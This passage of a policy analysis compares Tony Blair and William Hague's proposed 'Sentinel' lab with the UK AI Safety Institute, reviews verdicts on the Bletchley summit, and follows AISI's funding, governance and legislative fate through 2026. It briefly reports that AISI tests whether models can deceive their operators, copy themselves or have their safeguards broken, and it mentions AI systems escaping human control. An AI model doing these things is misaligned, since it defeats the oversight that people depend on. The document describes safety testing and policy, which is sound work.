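The summit's two most practical results, the testing statement and the scientific report, do not correspond to anything on the diplomatic list. Blair and Hague had also wanted testing and trusted advice for partner countries, but they expected Sentinel to provide both.

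Blair himself hoped that politicians would see the size of the challenge, and it is harder to judge whether they did. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, joined Sunak and the heads of AI companies for a closed session on questions such as when a model becomes dangerous. Many of the ministers present were the first in their countries to hold a digital brief. The politicians were certainly exposed to the issues, but nobody measured how much they understood, or how much of it concerned the opportunities that Blair cared about.

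### Outside verdicts

About a month before the summit, Keegan McBride of the University of Oxford predicted in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* (2023) that it would produce no meaningful or lasting international commitments. He gave three main reasons. First, he thought a small group with baseless fears of human extinction had gained too much influence over the agenda. Second, he said the organisers were ignoring existing bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which had achieved little because states wanted to use AI against their rivals. Third, he argued that Britain had little influence in a field dominated by American and Chinese developers, so it needed the United States, whose president would probably stay away.

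McBride was too pessimistic about what governments would sign. The focus on extreme risks did not put them off, and the United States sent Harris and joined both agreements. His stronger point was that leading companies had already promised the White House that they would have their models tested, internally and externally, before release, so their promise at Bletchley Park added less than it seemed to. But a group of governments now planned, for the first time, to do some of the testing and share the results.

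Two favourable verdicts followed within days of the summit. In one, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, pointed out that important guests had confirmed very late and that the event could have gone badly. He judged that two weeks earlier the results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He also called the summit's aims narrow, and suspected that British influence over AI had already peaked, because other countries were taking over the summits and the United States and Europe might soon turn voluntary arrangements into law.

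The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, was more enthusiastic. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough". Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, acknowledged that Carnegie staff had worked with the British on the summit and had argued for a scientific panel and for testing before release, so he was partly judging his own institute's work. He also credited all 28 governments, including China, with the commitment on testing, but the official statement names only ten countries and the EU. The mistake matters because a Chinese promise to test models before release would have been a far bigger achievement than a Chinese signature on general principles.

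Gill's assessment holds up best. He judged the summit by what a host with little power over the main AI companies could reasonably expect, which is close to the standard Blair had set in June. Later summits have strengthened McBride's doubts about lasting commitments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that a meeting in Seoul in May 2024 kept to the original aims, but the French hosts of the 2025 Paris summit turned to investment and pushed safety aside, and Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

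## How closely did the AI Safety Institute follow the Sentinel plan, and what did TBI later say it should become?

AISI tests advanced AI models much as Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to, but it has far less money, and its founders never intended it to become a regulator. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told Parliament in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

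### The two plans compared

| | Sentinel, as Blair and Hague proposed it | AISI, as ministers founded it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test, understand and control advanced AI, and look for safer kinds | Test advanced AI, research its safety and share the findings |
| Regulatory role | Advise on British rules and grow into an international regulator within five years | None |
| Budget | No figure, but DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a yardstick | The taskforce's 2024–25 funding, repeated each year for the rest of the decade |
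| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of a leading company's laboratory | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, with a chief executive to follow |
| Access to models | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Alan Turing Institute | Sentinel would take its AI funding | AISI would build on its work |
| Place in government | A national laboratory with freedoms like ARIA's | Part of the technology department |
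| International reach | Member countries sharing a laboratory, as at CERN | Shared test results, and a secretariat for Yoshua Bengio's scientific report |

The tests are close to what Blair and Hague had in mind. The department planned to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, how easily users could break its safeguards, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself. The department also planned to study harms to society, such as bias, which Blair and Hague did not list among Sentinel's objectives.

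AISI's research plans were more modest than Sentinel's search for alternatives to language models. The department said AISI might pursue neglected approaches to safer AI, but most of its examples, such as studying the effects of different training data, involved existing kinds of systems.

AISI also could not stop a company from releasing a model that had alarmed the institute's testers. The department wrote that AISI would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

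Other governments copied AISI instead of joining it. Ten other countries had set up similar bodies by November 2026, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Several of these bodies use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. AISI has also brought together more than 100 experts for Bengio's report, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Blair and Hague had hoped Sentinel would grow into an international network, and AISI has come quite close to that, though the network gives it no authority over companies in other countries.

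### The budget in numbers

The government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that two TBI staff wrote with four outside academics. Spread over the six financial years from 2024–25 to 2029–30, this is about £67 million a year, one-fifteenth of the £1 billion annual DeepMind budget that Blair and Hague used as a benchmark.

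More recent figures are hard to compare. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the government's backing at £360 million but did not give the period it covered, so the annual budget is unclear. The 2024 joint paper had already called for AISI to be more open about its funding and spending.

The gap with DeepMind is partly misleading, because DeepMind had to pay for the computing power to build its own models, while AISI tests other people's and has priority access to public supercomputers. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and paid those below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. Even if all 100 earned that much, their salaries would total only £14.5 million. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million that year.

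Blair and Hague overestimated how much a laboratory would need to spend to matter globally, at least in testing. The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts widely cited them. AISI's funding would not have been enough to make much progress on Sentinel's other aim, inventing rivals to language models.

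The government also promised the funding only on the condition that AISI showed it still needed the money. Blair and Hague wanted both the taskforce and Sentinel to be free from this kind of test.

### Did the report influence AISI?

The timing suggests that the report may have influenced ministers. Within five months of its publication, they had handed the taskforce's work on public services and British AI capabilities to policy officials, and turned its research team into a permanent safety institute. These changes made the taskforce much more like Sentinel than it had been in the spring.

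However, the taskforce predates the report, and AISI inherited its chair, researchers and advisory board. Five days after the report came out, companies had already promised the taskforce access to their models, so the talks had probably begun before publication. Ministers also did not adopt some of Blair and Hague's most distinctive ideas, including the transfer of the Turing's money, the freedoms modelled on ARIA and the path to becoming a regulator. They did adopt the idea of a state team testing the most capable models, but that was the part they were most likely to have reached without TBI.

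Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, has given a different account of its origins. He told The New York Times about a meeting at Downing Street in 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who said that the pace of progress had surprised even them. The newspaper traces the institute to this meeting and does not mention TBI. Sunak was speaking three years later, after becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, an appointment covered in *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs. His account is good evidence that the companies' warnings mattered to him, but it does not rule out other influences.

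No minister, adviser or June report author appears to have publicly credited the report with inspiring AISI. Chloe Smith did not mention Sentinel when she praised the report in June 2023, and the department's founding paper mentions neither Sentinel nor TBI. The 2024 joint paper does not claim any credit for TBI either, although it praises AISI at length and Tom Westgarth, one of the June report's four authors, helped with its research. This is only weak evidence that the report had no influence, because governments rarely thank think tanks for their ideas and a Conservative government had little to gain from thanking Tony Blair.

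TBI had access to officials by 2026. That year, openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026) reported that TBI had hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them back to their old job. This gave TBI a route into the department that makes AI policy, but it does not show that TBI shaped AISI.

The similarities are at least as likely to come from a shared source as from direct influence. Blair and Hague consulted people from DeepMind, and Sunak met its chief executive, so they could all have heard similar warnings and reached similar conclusions. The report may have made it easier for ministers to spend money on AI safety by showing that senior figures in both main parties supported it. There is no good evidence that the report was necessary for AISI's creation.

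### What the 2024 joint paper recommended

TBI's fullest assessment of AISI appears to be the 2024 joint paper, which it published ten months after the summit. Labour had won the general election that July and was drafting an AI bill. According to press reports at the time, the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length public body, which the government would fund but not run day to day.

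TBI wrote the paper with outside co-authors, so it doesn't express only TBI's views. Jakob Mökander and Marie Teo were the TBI authors. The others included Keegan McBride, who had predicted that the Bletchley summit would fail, and Helen Margetts, who was also a director at the Alan Turing Institute. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed. According to an editor's note, the co-authors did not necessarily agree with every point. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* described the paper as advice from experts in industry, academia and civil society.

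Mökander and the other co-authors supported making AISI an arm's-length body and wanted Parliament to guarantee its independence by law. They thought the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, had been less effective because it never became independent as planned. They saw a better model in the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data. The guardian is independent of the health department by law but cannot punish anyone, because the Information Commissioner's Office has those powers.

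TBI wanted a similar division of labour for AI. AISI would develop ways to test models, promote international standards, and help other organisations check whether companies' safety practices were adequate. It could run its own tests when these advanced the science, but companies would remain responsible for showing that their products were safe, probably by paying independent firms to assess them. AISI would monitor whether companies followed the rules and publish the results. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcement, and a new regulator for frontier AI might follow. Until then, ministers could have powers to penalise companies using AISI's evidence.

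The co-authors insisted that AISI itself "should not become a regulator". They argued that companies cooperated with it because they trusted it as a technical body, and that giving it powers to punish them would destroy this trust. They also warned the government not to define AISI's role solely in terms of national security. Many risks depend on who is using a model and for what, so they wanted AISI to share its findings with regulators in fields such as health care.

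This is a marked change from June 2023, when Blair and Hague hoped that Sentinel would grow into an international regulator. The change is smaller for Britain, where they had also wanted a separate regulator. In the joint paper, Mökander and colleagues kept AISI's advice close to the regulators but dropped the prospect of it becoming one. Blair and Hague had concluded from scientific uncertainty that regulators must do research, whereas Mökander and colleagues wanted to let the research mature before deciding on detailed rules.

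### What became of the advice

In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that it would no longer monitor risks to society such as misinformation and bias. This change went against the joint paper's advice on national security, but the institute did not stop studying societal risks entirely. A study it published later that year found that chatbots can change people's political opinions, and in 2026 it was still studying how AI might manipulate human behaviour.

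The AI bill did not become law. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The following month, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that ministers would explore using a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI, including systems that escape human control. They were also considering how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. Such rules could help to contain an accident, but they are no substitute for binding safety commitments from the companies that build the models.

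AISI has no statute of its own and has moved closer to ministers. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, set up an AI Taskforce to promote growth and improve public services. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham, as Blair and Hague had wanted for the 2023 taskforce. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced that responsibility for AISI would also move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Burnham abolished the technology department, which had housed AISI. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the department had not yet been reassigned.

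The same month, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, would also advise the taskforce on security. By the end of November AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's website still described it as part of the abolished department. Being close to the prime minister may help AISI to be heard, but it is the opposite of the "limited political control" that Mökander and colleagues recommended.

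The joint paper seems to remain TBI's most detailed public advice on AISI. TBI's work on AI in 2025 included a survey of more than 3,700 British adults, covered in Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. The survey found that 38 per cent saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20 per cent as an opportunity. TBI urged the government to prioritise winning public trust, because lack of trust was the greatest barrier to people using AI.

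### Testing without legal powers

Experience gives some support to keeping AISI separate from any regulator. Companies have given AISI early access to their models, and its testers tell them about weaknesses so that the companies can fix them. A company that expected a fine for each weakness would have reason to show the testers less. But the joint paper's plan would also put some of the companies' trust at risk, because a company might be just as wary of penalties that ministers based on AISI's evidence as of penalties from AISI itself.

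The main objection to a tester without powers is that it depends on consent. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers are told nothing about how companies train their leading models, although Blair and Hague had wanted Sentinel to see the code and other details. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was softening towards international work on AI safety.

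A British law might not have prevented this, because the obstacle was the American government. Companies given conflicting demands by the two governments could have obeyed the American one and kept their models out of Britain. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave this risk as his reason for rejecting a law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reported that he also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, and that officials feared AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quoted Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

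Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the parliamentary committee on business, replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. It can, but this power is limited because most AI development happens elsewhere, as Mökander and colleagues had pointed out in 2024, so keeping a model out of Britain does little to make it safer. A duty to test would be more effective if several large markets imposed it together, as Blair and Hague had envisaged when they suggested international legislation.

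None of this explains why AISI is still not independent. Parliament could establish it in law and protect it from ministers without placing any new duty on AI companies, so the fear of losing access to their models is not a reason to reject that part of the 2024 advice.
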